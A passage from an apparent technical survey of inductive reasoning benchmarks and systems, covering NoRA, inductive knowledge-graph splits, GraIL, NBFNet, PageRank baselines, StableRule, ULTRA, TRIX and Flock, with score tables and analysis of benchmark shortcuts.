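Das and colleagues also trained the systems on a separate set without ambiguous facts and built matching test sets.

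### Scores on NoRA

The Edge Transformer expects at most one relation per pair, so Das and colleagues tested two versions. The single-edge version keeps one relation for each pair and ignores the others. The multi-edge version averages their vectors. RAT is an earlier transformer whose attention takes relations into account. The table shows exact-match scores. The column marked "no ambiguity" comes from the data without ambiguous facts, and the others from the data with them:

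| System | Like training | Off-path | Off-path, no ambiguity | Depth | Width | Backtrack load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, multi-edge | 0.900 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.493 | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Edge Transformer, single-edge | 0.885 | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.741 | 0.703 | 0.245 |
| RAT, multi-edge | 0.900 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.676 | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| EpiGNN, multiplication | 0.520 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.604 | 0.491 | 0.156 |
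| NBFNet | 0.576 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.531 | 0.460 | 0.153 |
| R-GCN | 0.347 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.672 | 0.283 | 0.051 |

The multi-edge Edge Transformer's score fell from 0.900 to 0.037 on questions with more off-path facts than in training, and no system scored above 0.110 on these. EpiGNN, the best system on STaR, answered only about half the questions that resembled its training data. Das and colleagues attribute the graph neural networks' weak results to designs that follow paths.

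Exact match somewhat exaggerates the failure, because only one of the relations asked for may need an off-path fact. For example, "maternal aunt" may need one when "aunt" does not. Das and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores for each relation, weighted by the relation's frequency. By this measure, the multi-edge Edge Transformer scored 0.504 on the off-path test.

Das and colleagues left R5 and NCRL out of the table because they can use only paths, and the conditional theorem provers because they are too slow for so many rules and cannot represent constraints. The scores therefore measure how well neural networks without explicit rules handle off-path reasoning, but they do not cover systems such as GLIDR, which can learn rules with branches and cycles.

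### Why ambiguity and depth looked easy

Two results in the table are suspiciously good. Most systems did reasonably well on the width test, although more ambiguous questions should be harder. R-GCN did better on deep questions than on questions like those in training.

Das et al. traced the result for width to a shortcut, which they illustrate with an example about Rob. His colleague is either Sean or Shah, and it must be Sean because Shah is underage. Colleagues live in the same place, so a system has to identify Rob's colleague to answer where he lives. The question of how Rob is related to his sister Daisy also has a width of 2, but a system can answer it while ignoring the colleagues.

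Only 390 of the 6,452 questions in the width test required the system to rule out one of the options, so most of the test did not measure reasoning about ambiguity. The Edge Transformer answered 51% of those 390 correctly and 81% of the rest.

The depth result has a different cause. Das and colleagues generated the stories at random, and deep questions in random stories tend to have few off-path facts, which makes them easier in that respect. Among questions with the same backtrack load and width, the multi-edge Edge Transformer scored above 0.8 at depth 4 but only about 0.2 to 0.6 at depth 6, which is within the training limit.

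Depth also depends on how the benchmark's designers write the rules. Suppose Tim is Lisa's father and Mona is Lisa's sister. Proving that Mona is Tim's daughter takes six steps with NoRA's rules, but a system that has learned a single rule for this pattern needs only one step. Backtrack load has the same weakness because it counts steps, while the off-path edge count does not depend on the number of steps.

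### Version 1.1 and a biomedical variant

A system could fail on random stories because its training data lacked information it needed. Das and colleagues addressed this in NoRA 1.1, which builds test questions out of training questions. They delete one fact from a training story and insert a second training story that implies the deleted fact. A system that can combine what it learned from the two stories therefore has all the information it needs. If each story has two off-path facts, the combined story can have four. Version 1.1 has no ambiguous facts and allows up to three off-path facts in training. The systems still did badly on questions with more off-path facts, so missing information in the training data cannot be the main cause.

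The biomedical variant, HetioNet, gives a different result. It has 55 rules about drugs, genes and diseases. For example, a drug can treat a disease only if it relieves the disease and has no side effects, and the evidence about side effects may lie off the path between the drug and the disease. Training questions had at most two off-path facts and the off-path test questions had three. These are the exact-match scores:

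| System | Like training | Depth | Off-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, single-edge | 0.838 | 0.907 | 0.495 |
| RAT, multi-edge | 0.784 | 0.671 | 0.641 |
| EpiGNN, minimum | 0.714 | 0.351 | 0.772 |
| NBFNet | 0.742 | 0.428 | 0.576 |

EpiGNN was the best system on off-path questions and did better on them than on questions like those in training. Das and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum suits these rules. The whole task is also easier than NoRA, since only two or three relations are possible between two kinds of entity, compared with many between two people in NoRA. The collapse on NoRA is therefore not a general result about off-path reasoning, because its size depends on the rules and the number of possible answers.

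### Small graphs that defeat the Edge Transformer

*Project Auto-World* looked for hard questions without deciding in advance what makes them hard. A language model wrote small programs that build family graphs one fact at a time under the NoRA 1.1 rules. An evolutionary search kept the programs whose graphs the Edge Transformer got wrong, and the language model then tried to improve them. The graphs had at most eight entities, so their size did not cause the errors.

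One type of question the search found has an off-path edge count of zero, but the network still gets it wrong. In the paper's example, the graph has five people, and the task is to work out that one of them is another's grandfather. The proof needs the fact that someone is a woman, which the graph does not state and the system has to infer. The off-path edge count leaves this fact out because it covers only given facts. Every model in that analysis got the question wrong.

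Training on more varied questions raised accuracy considerably. The paper trained a new Edge Transformer on 13 combined sources of questions, including NoRA's own harder test sets, and then on questions from a new search. This network scored 86% to 87% on questions from four independent runs of the original search, compared with 50% to 68% for networks trained on data from a single run. On questions from a separate search by a coding agent, it scored 57% and the other networks scored 3% to 15%.

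Das and colleagues suggested that off-path reasoning may require fundamentally different architectures. The retrained network's performance is evidence that part of the problem lies in the training data. But because the network was trained on NoRA's harder test sets, it no longer had to generalise to more off-path facts than it saw in training, and a different architecture may still be needed for that.

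### Language models that know the rules

The systems in the NoRA table can answer wrongly either because they never learned a rule or because they failed to apply it. To separate these causes, Das and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, the complete list of rules and two worked examples. They used only stories without ambiguity. The rules were already familiar to models of this kind. When the smaller o4-mini was given only the conditions of each rule, it correctly completed 96.1% of the rules.

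o3 was nearly perfect on questions without off-path facts. With three off-path facts and a depth of 7, it answered none correctly. It did slightly better on some deeper questions, but a shortcut explains this. NoRA's list has no rule that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, so proving it takes at least four steps. o3 already knew the rule, and every question it solved with a depth above 9 contained this pattern. Das and colleagues also asked o3 which rules it had used. It mostly named relevant rules but left out many of the necessary ones, especially for questions with off-path facts.

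Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, ran a similar test on STaR. They gave o3-mini a table with the possible results of combining any two relations and asked 50 questions of each size. These are its accuracies for paths of nine relations:

| Number of paths | Spatial | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 78% |
| Two | 48% | 44% |
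| Three | 30% | 30% |

Guessing would give 12.5% on the spatial puzzles and about 8% on the temporal ones. o3-mini followed long paths well, so its main difficulty was combining the results of several paths. EpiGNN, which had to learn the table from examples, did much better.

Khalid and colleagues also trained several open language models on STaR puzzles and found that they relied on a shortcut. If a path contains only "equal" and at most one other relation, the answer is that other relation, or "equal" if there is none. The models learned to spot such paths even in larger puzzles, but remained poor at inferring relations that required combining others.

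Both studies date from 2025, and newer language models have since replaced o3 and o3-mini, so the scores do not show what current models can do. *QSTRBench* (2026) tests 32 language models, from large commercial ones to small open ones, on three temporal and six spatial systems of relations. It is close to STaR but does not cover NoRA's family rules. Apparently no one has published a test of later language models on NoRA itself. *Project Auto-World* used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only to generate puzzles for the Edge Transformer.

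## Real knowledge graphs with unseen entities

Tests on real knowledge graphs measure link prediction, whereas CLUTRR and NoRA test exact deduction. In the inductive setting, researchers usually train a system on one piece of a real graph and test how well it predicts missing facts in another piece that shares no entities with the first.

### Cutting one graph into two

Teru and colleagues built the most widely used tests of this kind from WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995. To make a training graph, they picked several entities at random and added everything within a few steps of them, capping the number of new neighbours at each step. They then removed the training graph from the original and sampled a test graph from the remainder in the same way. The system trains on the training graph, receives most of the facts in the test graph as evidence, and must predict the rest.

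They made four versions of each pair, v1 to v4. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, give these sizes for the first and last:

| Version | Relations | Training entities | Training facts | Test entities | Facts given at test time | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR v1 | 9 | 2,746 | 5,410 | 922 | 1,618 | 373 |
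| WN18RR v4 | 9 | 3,861 | 7,940 | 7,084 | 12,334 | 2,823 |
| FB15k-237 v1 | 180 | 1,594 | 4,245 | 1,093 | 1,993 | 411 |
| FB15k-237 v4 | 219 | 4,707 | 27,203 | 3,051 | 11,714 | 2,840 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 14 | 3,103 | 4,687 | 225 | 833 | 201 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 76 | 2,092 | 7,546 | 2,795 | 7,073 | 1,447 |

Some of the tests are very small. On NELL-995 v1, a single query changes the score by half a percentage point.

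Teru and colleagues ranked each true fact against 50 false ones, made by swapping in random entities. These false facts rarely reveal that a rule is too general, and on FB15k-237 a system can reject most of them by checking entity types alone.

### GraIL: the part of the graph between two entities

Teru and colleagues used these graphs to test their own system, GraIL, a graph neural network that stores no vector for any particular entity. It scores a possible fact in three steps:

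- It cuts out the part of the graph that lies on short paths between the two entities.
- It labels each entity in that part with its distances from the two. For grandparent(Ada, Dan), Ben gets the label (1, 1) because he is one step from each.
- It passes messages through this part, with weights that depend on the relation in question, and turns the result into a score.

Teru and colleagues proved that GraIL can represent any chain rule if it has one layer per condition in the rule's body. In their proof, the weights let each layer pass messages along only one relation. For the grandparent rule, both layers use only parent facts. If only Ada starts with a non-zero value, Ben's value becomes non-zero after the first layer and Dan's after the second, so Dan's final value is non-zero exactly when the rule applies. With several chain rules, GraIL can count how many apply.

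The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training finds them. Teru and colleagues concluded from GraIL's high scores that it learns chain rules and more complex patterns, but a ranking score does not show which patterns a network uses.

GraIL also discards facts attached to only one end of the path. For aunt(Clara, Dan), it removes Finn, so it cannot use the marriage that shows Clara is a woman. Keeping all the nearby entities lowered its AUC-PR on FB15k-237 v3 from 91.7% to 84.3%, while its score on the training data was above 99%, which suggests that it had memorised irrelevant detail.

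GraIL's main practical problem is speed, because it has to extract a new subgraph for every candidate. In *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimated that GraIL would take about a month to rank all candidates for the FB15k-237 test set. Neural LP and DRUM took 2.1 minutes, and the paper's system, NBFNet, took 4 minutes.

### NBFNet: a general way to add up paths

NBFNet starts from the observation that many methods score a pair of entities by combining the paths between them. Zhu and colleagues write this as one formula, for a source entity u, a target entity v and a relation q in question:

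h(u, v) = ⊕ over all paths from u to v of [w(e₁) ⊗ w(e₂) ⊗ … ⊗ w(eₙ)]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the facts along a path, and w gives each fact a value that may depend on q. The operation ⊗ combines the facts within a path, and ⊕ combines the paths. Different choices give different methods:

| Method | Within a path (⊗) | Between paths (⊕) | Value of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | add | minimum | 1 |
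| Number of paths | multiply | add | 1 |
| Neural LP and DRUM | multiply | add | a learned weight for its relation |
| NBFNet | a learned operation on vectors | a learned operation on vectors | a learned vector for its relation |

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so NBFNet does not list them. It works outwards from the source, one step at a time:

hₜ(v) = h₀(v) ⊕ [⊕ over all facts that link some x to v of hₜ₋₁(x) ⊗ w(fact)]

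The shortest distances from Ada in the six-person family can be computed step by step, following facts in either direction. Ada starts at 0 and everyone else at infinity. Ben's distance becomes 1 in the first step, Dan's and Clara's become 2 in the second, and Eva's and Finn's become 3 in the third. Each step goes through every fact once, however many paths there are, and one run scores all candidates for a query.

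NBFNet replaces the numbers with vectors of 32 entries. The source entity starts with a learned vector for the queried relation, and all other entities start with zero vectors. Each step has its own fact vectors, so the network can distinguish a father's mother from a mother's father.

On the full FB15k-237 graph, with known entities, NBFNet's learned operations raised the MRR from DRUM's 0.343 to 0.415. NBFNet scored 0.345 with two steps, 0.409 with four, 0.415 with six and 0.416 with eight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that paths of more than six facts contribute almost nothing, so this benchmark does little to test long chains of reasoning.

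### Scores against 50 candidates

The next table gives Hits@10, in percent, averaged over the four versions of each graph. Each system ranked the true answer against 50 random candidates. RuleN is the rule miner from the LogInfer tests.

| System | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 64.2 | 55.2 | 70.7 |
| DRUM | 64.2 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
| RuleN | 71.0 | 75.2 | 68.5 |
| GraIL | 73.2 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
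| NBFNet | 90.9 | 92.4 | not tested |

The differentiable rule learners did worse than the rule miner on WN18RR and FB15k-237. Neural LP and DRUM also had the same score to two decimal places on nine of the 12 graphs, even though DRUM can express combinations of rules that Neural LP cannot. This is probably because both give a positive score to any entity they can reach by a path within their length limit, and few random candidates are reachable. Hits@10 then mostly measures whether a path exists, and hardly depends on which rules the system has learned.

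NBFNet's 92.4% on FB15k-237 is still below the 93.8% of Ott and colleagues' type-only baseline.

In three of the four versions of WN18RR, systems did better on new entities than on the training graph, although Teru and colleagues write that they did worse. On v1, GraIL's AUC-PR rose from 89.0% for hidden facts in the training graph to 94.3% in the new graph, and RuleN's rose from 81.8% to 90.3%. New entities should not make the task easier, so the sampled test graphs may be easier.

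### Scores against all entities

Later studies often rank the true answer against every entity in the test graph. *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* tests Q-GNN this way. Q-GNN resembles NBFNet, but its messages also depend on the entity in the question. The relevant evidence can differ between entities even when the relation is the same, as with films for James Cameron's profession and football for Lionel Messi's.

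Q-GNN describes an unseen entity using its type and the facts around it. The language model DeepSeek-V3 supplied the types for FB15k-237 and NELL-995, partly from its own general knowledge, so Q-GNN receives information on those two graphs that the other systems do not.

The table shows Hits@10 in percent, again averaged over four versions. The scores for Neural LP and NBFNet come from *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024), and the others from He and colleagues.

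| System | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 67.6 | not reported | not reported |
| DRUM | 67.6 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| GraIL | 65.8 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| NBFNet or a close variant | 73.4 | 66.2 | not reported |
| Q-GNN | 72.7 | 65.0 | 62.7 |

On FB15k-237, GraIL was 24 points ahead of DRUM with 50 random candidates but is 14 points behind with all entities as candidates. He and colleagues did not compare Q-GNN with NBFNet, which scores higher on six of the eight graphs where both have results. On NELL-995, DRUM, from 2019, has about the same Hits@10 as Q-GNN, though Q-GNN has a higher MRR on all four versions.

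Scores from different papers are not fully comparable, even for the same system. DRUM's Hits@10 on NELL-995 v1 was 19.4% in Teru and colleagues' test with 50 candidates and 87.3% in He and colleagues' test with all candidates. Adding candidates cannot improve the rank of the true answer, so the two papers must have trained or scored DRUM differently. Papers still often copy baseline scores. For example, *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* takes all its baseline scores from the original papers and acknowledges that their settings, such as the number of negatives, may differ.

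### PageRank, a method that ignores relations

Shomer and colleagues found that a method with no training and no access to the relations does well on most of these graphs. Personalized PageRank imagines a walker who starts at the entity in the question and follows a random link at each step. Before each step, there is a fixed probability α that the walker jumps back to the start. The score of every entity is the long-run share of time the walker spends there:

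scores = α · Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ · Wᵏ · x

The sum covers walks of every length k, starting from 0. The vector x has a 1 for the starting entity and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by W moves the walker one random step. Short walks count more because the factor (1 − α)ᵏ shrinks as k grows. With α = 0.15, it is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five.

In the six-person family, starting from Ada and ignoring the labels and directions of the facts, the scores with α = 0.15 are:

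| Ben | Ada | Clara | Dan | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Suppose the hidden fact is again parent(Ada, Clara). With Ben filtered out and Ada herself excluded, Clara ties with Dan for first place. If the graph also contains a hundred unrelated families, everyone in them scores 0. PageRank therefore ranks Clara near the top of several hundred people without distinguishing the parent relation from any other, and it would return the same list for any other question about Ada.

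When the correct answer was ranked against all entities, PageRank's Hits@10 averaged 66.0% on the four WN18RR versions and 42.7% on the four FB15k-237 versions, both slightly higher than GraIL's averages. Across 18 inductive datasets, including some with new relations, Shomer and colleagues found that PageRank scored on average only 25% to 29% below the best of the trained systems. On one of these datasets, ILPC-L, PageRank scored higher, 22.5% against 14.6%.

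PageRank is also a special case of NBFNet's formula. It sets the value of each fact to the probability of following that link, multiplies the values along each path, and adds the products across paths. NBFNet could therefore learn something close to this shortcut.

### Why the sampled graphs favour nearby entities

PageRank works when the entities in true facts are closer together than those in false ones. Across 25 datasets, Shomer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between this difference in distance and PageRank's Hits@10. The full FB15k-237 graph is so well connected that the difference is small, and PageRank's Hits@10 is only 2.7%.

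Sampling increases the difference in distance between true and false facts, because cutting out a training graph and then a test graph removes many links. Two entities in a true fact usually have several short connections, so they stay close when some of these disappear. Two unrelated entities may have only one or two, and losing them leaves only a long path. In the sampled graphs, the average distance for false facts rose sharply, while the distance for true facts stayed about the same.

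Shomer and colleagues tried to fix the procedure by changing its settings. They generated 51 datasets from FB15k-237, using 17 combinations of the number of starting entities and the cap on neighbours. PageRank's average Hits@10 ranged from 16.6% to 40.8% across the combinations. It was lowest when the training graph had only about 7,600 facts, which leaves little to learn from.

They then replaced the procedure. Graph partitioning algorithms divide a graph into communities with many links inside and few between them. Shomer and colleagues used one community for training and one or two others for testing. Because few links cross the boundaries, separating the communities hardly changes the distances inside them. The authors also chose communities whose properties resembled those of the whole graph. Besides WN18RR, they used CoDEx-M, a general-knowledge graph, and HetioNet, a biomedical one.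 These are PageRank's Hits@10 scores in percent:

| Graph | Original graph | Old inductive versions | New inductive versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 46.2 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| CoDEx-M | 9.0 | 21.1 | 11.2 |
| HetioNet | 2.4 | none | 2.7 |

Shomer and colleagues did not make a new version of FB15k-237 in which only the entities are new. FB15k-237 has so many relations that keeping the same ones in every community would have meant deleting many facts.

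Trained systems also scored lower on the new WN18RR graphs, as these Hits@10 averages show:

| System | WN18RR, old | WN18RR, new | CoDEx-M, new | HetioNet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 66.0 | 45.1 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Neural LP | 67.6 | 26.4 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 52.5 | 43.6 | 75.0 |

NBFNet's lead over PageRank on WN18RR is now seven points, about the same as the earlier six. The new procedure removes the shortcut that sampling added, but not the one already present in WN18RR. PageRank still scores 66.2% on one of the two new test graphs.

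CoDEx-M and HetioNet are much better evidence. NBFNet beats PageRank by 32 points on CoDEx-M and by 72 on HetioNet, so it must use more than closeness. Neural LP did worse than PageRank on the new WN18RR graphs. Some of its training runs on the other two graphs failed almost completely, so its averages there are unreliable.

Shomer and colleagues checked one other cue on the old graphs, the number of facts an entity appears in, and it reached only 2% to 23%. They did not check entity types, which Ott and colleagues' baseline uses. Types and closeness are different cues, so a system that ranked nearby entities of a suitable type highest could plausibly do better than one using either cue alone, still without learning a rule.

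### Changed frequencies: StableRule

The test entities in these benchmarks are new, but the mixture of facts is meant to be roughly the same as in training. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning under Agnostic Distribution Shift*, study what happens when that mixture changes. Suppose the task is to predict employers, and most people in the training graph are journalists. The graph then has many paths through newspapers and interviews, and few through coaches and trophies. If the test questions are about footballers, a rule learner may have poorly estimated how useful the relevant rules are.

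StableRule samples paths by random walk and learns to predict which relation, if any, directly links the two ends. Like NCRL, it merges neighbouring relations until a single vector represents the whole path. It adds a weight for each sampled path, chosen to make the features in these vectors statistically independent.

For example, one feature might mark paths through a colleague, which are good evidence about someone's employer, and another might mark paths connected with journalism. In a batch of eight paths, three have both features, three have neither, one has only the first, and one has only the second. The features usually occur together, so the network can't easily tell which of them matters. If the six paths with both or neither each have a weight of ⅔ and the other two each have a weight of 2, each of the four combinations has a total weight of 2. Knowing one feature then gives no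 information about the other.

StableRule has to find such weights for many features at once. For every pair of features i and j, it reduces the square of this difference:

average(w · Zᵢ · Zⱼ) − average(w · Zᵢ) × average(w · Zⱼ)

Z holds the feature values, w holds the path weights, and the averages run over the batch. The difference is zero when the weighted features are uncorrelated. The system also applies the formula to powers of the features, which catches some nonlinear relationships. For each batch, it first adjusts the weights and then trains the network, multiplying the error on each path by its weight.

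### How the test groups differ

Liu and colleagues tested StableRule on seven graphs. For six of them (the family data, Kinship, UMLS, WN18RR, FB15k-237 and the general-knowledge graph YAGO3-10), they split the test facts into five groups of about equal size. Each group contained facts with similar numbers of paths of each type between their two entities. For the seventh, DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, the task was to predict who wrote each paper, and the groups were papers from the United States, China, Germany, France and Japan.

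The table gives MRR in percent, averaged over the five groups, for StableRule and NCRL:

| Graph | NCRL | StableRule |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| Kinship | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| UMLS | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| WN18RR | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| YAGO3-10 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| DBLP | 58.5 | 65.7 |

Removing the path weights lowered StableRule's MRR on FB15k-237 from 41.2 to 38.9, almost the same as NCRL's score, so the weights account for the gain over NCRL. StableRule's scores also varied less between groups than NCRL's on the first six graphs. On the family data, for example, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for StableRule and 1.6 for NCRL.

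However, the gains do not show that StableRule handles a shift better. The five groups together make up the original test set, so averaging over them gives nearly the same result as an ordinary test. In the ordinary test on FB15k-237, StableRule scored 41.5 and NCRL 39.3, a gap of 2.2 points compared with 2.4 when averaged over the groups. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain in the ordinary test to the weights also correcting a bias in how the system samples paths.

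These groups also do not closely resemble the shift from journalists to footballers. Training still uses the usual mixture of facts, including the types of path that dominate each test group. The groups are defined by the paths that lead to the correct answer, which nobody would know when asking a real question.

The DBLP groups are more realistic because countries differ in how researchers cite and collaborate. One useful pattern, a paper citing earlier work by one of its own authors, covered 30% to 42% of the cases, depending on the country. StableRule beat NCRL in every country, by 4 to 11 points, but the gap between its best and worst country was 13 points, compared with 8 for NCRL. Here too, the training graph was not limited to some of the countries.

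Liu and colleagues also tested the models on three graphs with new entities, again with five groups. On FB15k-237, StableRule's MRR fell from 41.2 to 38.9 and NBFNet's from 39.2 to 37.9, while Neural LP's fell from 31.5 to 14.4. StableRule scored higher than NBFNet on FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10 but lower on WN18RR. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to combining new entities with changed frequencies, though the groups have the same weaknesses as before.

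### Good rankings from doubtful rules

A system can get a good ranking score with rules that make no sense. Liu and colleagues print some of the rules that NCRL learned on YAGO3-10. One of them infers where something is located from the location of its academic advisor. Places have no academic advisors, so the rule never applies to the places in the test and does not lower the ranking score. For the same relation, StableRule learned that a place is probably located where its neighbour is, which makes sense but has exceptions at borders.

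NBFNet does not produce a list of rules. For a single prediction, Zhu and colleagues estimate how much each path contributed by measuring how the score responds to small changes in the facts along it. When NBFNet predicted that the comedian Oliver Hardy was American, the most important path led through an American who impersonates him. This is a sensible clue, but it does not show that NBFNet would draw the same conclusion about other people with an American impersonator, as a sound rule would require.

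A high score in these tests therefore shows that a system can rank facts about entities it has never seen. On graphs such as HetioNet, where PageRank fails, it also shows that the system uses more than how close entities are in the graph. It does not show that the system has learned rules that hold on other graphs. Morris and colleagues' R-GCNs, for example, did well on one of these benchmarks even though they had no sound Datalog rules.

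The training and test graphs come from the same source, which further limits the conclusion, because the same kinds of facts tend to be recorded in both. If Freebase lists the spouses of actors more often than those of engineers, a system can exploit this in both graphs. A graph compiled by other people might cover different kinds of facts, and it would probably use different relations as well.

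## Graphs whose relations are also unseen

The grandparent rule derives nothing on a graph that has no relation called parent. The weights of Neural LP and DRUM are also useless there, because each weight belongs to a particular relation. *GRAPHORACLE* (Du, Liu and Zhang, 2026) lists DRUM and RLogic among the methods that can handle new entities but not new relations.

Even when a graph's relations are new, the way they connect to one another can carry over from the training graph. A family graph often contains chains in which A is a parent of B and B is a parent of C, and it may also state that A is a grandparent of C. A graph of companies may show the same pattern with "owner" and "indirect owner". A system can use this similarity if it describes each relation by its connections to other relations and ignores its name.

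### ULTRA: a graph of relations

*Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ULTRA, a neural network of this kind that answers a query such as grandparent(Ben, ?) in three steps.

First, it builds a second graph in which every node is a relation of the original graph or the inverse of one. Four kinds of edge join the relations:

- First to first: some entity comes first in a fact of each relation.
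- Second to second: some entity comes second in a fact of each relation.
- Second to first: some entity comes second in a fact of one relation and first in a fact of the other.
- First to second: the same connection in the opposite direction.

Second, ULTRA computes a vector for every relation relative to the query. The queried relation starts with a vector of ones and all others start with zeros. Each layer then updates every relation v:

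hᵥ ← update(hᵥ, Σ h_w ⊙ eₖ)

The sum covers every relation w that an edge of kind k joins to v. Each kind of edge k has a trained vector eₖ, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The starting values depend on the query, so the relation parent gets one vector for a query about grandparents and another for a query about sisters.

Third, ULTRA runs a modified NBFNet on the original graph, starting from Ben. The vectors from the second step replace NBFNet's trained relation vectors, because those would tie the model to one set of relations. Each message is the sender's vector multiplied by the relation's vector. A small final network turns each person's vector into a score.

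ULTRA's 177,000 trained parameters can be used on any graph because they belong to the four kinds of edge and to the shared update and scoring functions. Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-M together, then tested it on 54 other graphs without further training (zero-shot). Its average MRR was 0.366. A version with only one kind of edge scored 0.316, and versions that also ignored the query when computing relation vectors scored below 0.2.

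### One structure under two names

These two small graphs have the same structure:

| | Family | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Given | parent(Ada, Ben) | owner(Apex, Birch) |
| Given | parent(Ben, Dan) | owner(Birch, Cedar) |
| Given | parent(Dan, Eva) | owner(Cedar, Dune) |
| Given | grandparent(Ada, Dan) | indirect-owner(Apex, Cedar) |
| Hidden | grandparent(Ben, Eva) | indirect-owner(Birch, Dune) |

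In the family graph, three edges lead from grandparent to parent. The first exists because Ada comes first in facts of both relations, the second because Dan comes second in facts of both, and the third because Dan comes second in the grandparent fact and first in parent(Dan, Eva). The fourth kind of edge is missing because Ada, who comes first in the grandparent fact, does not come second in any parent fact.

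Suppose one entry of the trained edge vectors is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for these three kinds of edge. For the query grandparent(Ben, ?), grandparent starts with 1 in that entry, so parent receives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8 in the first layer. In the company graph, the same three edges lead from indirect-owner to owner, so owner also receives 0.8. The vectors also match in every later layer.

The third step performs the same arithmetic on both graphs. Messages from Ben reach Eva through Dan, and messages from Birch reach Dune through Cedar, so Eva and Dune get the same score. If the network ranks Eva first for Ben after training on families, it will also rank Dune first for Birch, although it has never processed a fact about companies.

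Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Double Equivariance for Inductive Link Prediction*, call this property double equivariance, meaning that renaming the entities and relations changes only the names in the answers. They proved that ULTRA has it. InGram, an earlier system with a graph of relations, starts from random vectors, so it has the property only on average. Averaging its scores over several random starts made it more accurate on all their test pairs.

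Real graphs never match this exactly, so in practice transfer depends on how similar their patterns are.

### TRIX: which entities connect two relations

ULTRA's graph of relations records that two relations share an entity, but not which one. It may show that some author is an editor and that some editor is a reviewer, without showing whether one person is all three. *TRIX* (Zhang, Galkin and colleagues, 2025) attaches the shared entities to each edge and updates relation vectors and entity vectors in turn, so that each can draw on the other. The paper proves that TRIX can distinguish every pair of possible facts that ULTRA can, and some that ULTRA cannot. TRIX needs about ten times as much computation as ULTRA to predict entities.

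Du and colleagues argue that on graphs with many relations, almost any two relations may share an entity, so the graph of relations becomes dense and accidental connections hide the useful ones. Their system keeps only second-to-first edges, which show when one relation can follow another along a path.

### Flock: same role, different meaning

Kim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FLOCK*, point out a limit that ULTRA and TRIX share. If two relations have exactly the same connections, a deterministic network that ignores names must give them the same vector, even if they have opposite meanings. Suppose a graph contains these facts:

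- Ann likes Bob, Bob likes Cem, and Bob dislikes Fay.
- Ann dislikes Gus, Gus dislikes Hal, and Gus likes Ida.

Swapping "likes" with "dislikes", and Bob, Cem and Fay with Gus, Hal and Ida, gives the same graph, so the two relations get the same vector. Suppose the query is for Ann's friends. Bob, whom Ann likes, likes Cem and dislikes Fay, so Cem seems the better guess. But the network reaches both through Bob along relations with identical vectors, so it gives them the same score. Further training cannot change this because the network's design causes it.

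Flock, by Kim and colleagues, samples random walks through the graph. It replaces entity names along each walk with numbers and relation names with Greek letters, in order of appearance. The walk from Ann through Bob to Cem becomes 1 α 2 α 3, and the walk to Fay becomes 1 α 2 β 3. A recurrent neural network processes these sequences, so it can distinguish a repeated relation from two different ones. Flock combines the results for each entity and relation across walks, repeats the process several times, and then computes scores.

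Each run draws different walks, so "likes" and "dislikes" usually get different vectors in any single run. Over many runs, though, their vectors follow the same distribution, so the names make no difference on average. At test time, Flock averages the scores from several runs.

Kim and colleagues tested this on PETALS, 220 artificial puzzles in which the right and wrong answers differ only in this way. ULTRA and TRIX got 50%, the same as guessing, and Flock got 100%. The researchers trained and tested the systems on the same puzzles, so the result shows what each system can represent, not whether it generalises.

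Flock still cannot identify "likes" as the friendlier relation. Bob and Gus have matching positions in the example, so on average they get the same score as possible friends of Ann. The names would show which relation is friendlier, and a language model can read names. In the TRIX paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting a whole graph, about 700,000 tokens, into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro and asking for the relation between two entities. With real names, the model did nearly as well as TRIX. When words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the names around the queried entity, its predictions became unreliable. When all names became numbers, reshuffled for each run, it gave consistent answers across three runs for only 38.5% of the queries. The test covered 30 sampled queries, and Google has since released much stronger models.

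### Reification: facts as nodes

*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) changes the data instead of the network, turning every fact into a node. For example, parent(Ada, Ben) becomes a node linked to Ada as its subject, Ben as its object, and a node for the relation parent. Each link also exists in reverse, so every graph uses the same six kinds of link. All parent facts link to the same relation node, which has no name or trained vector of its own.

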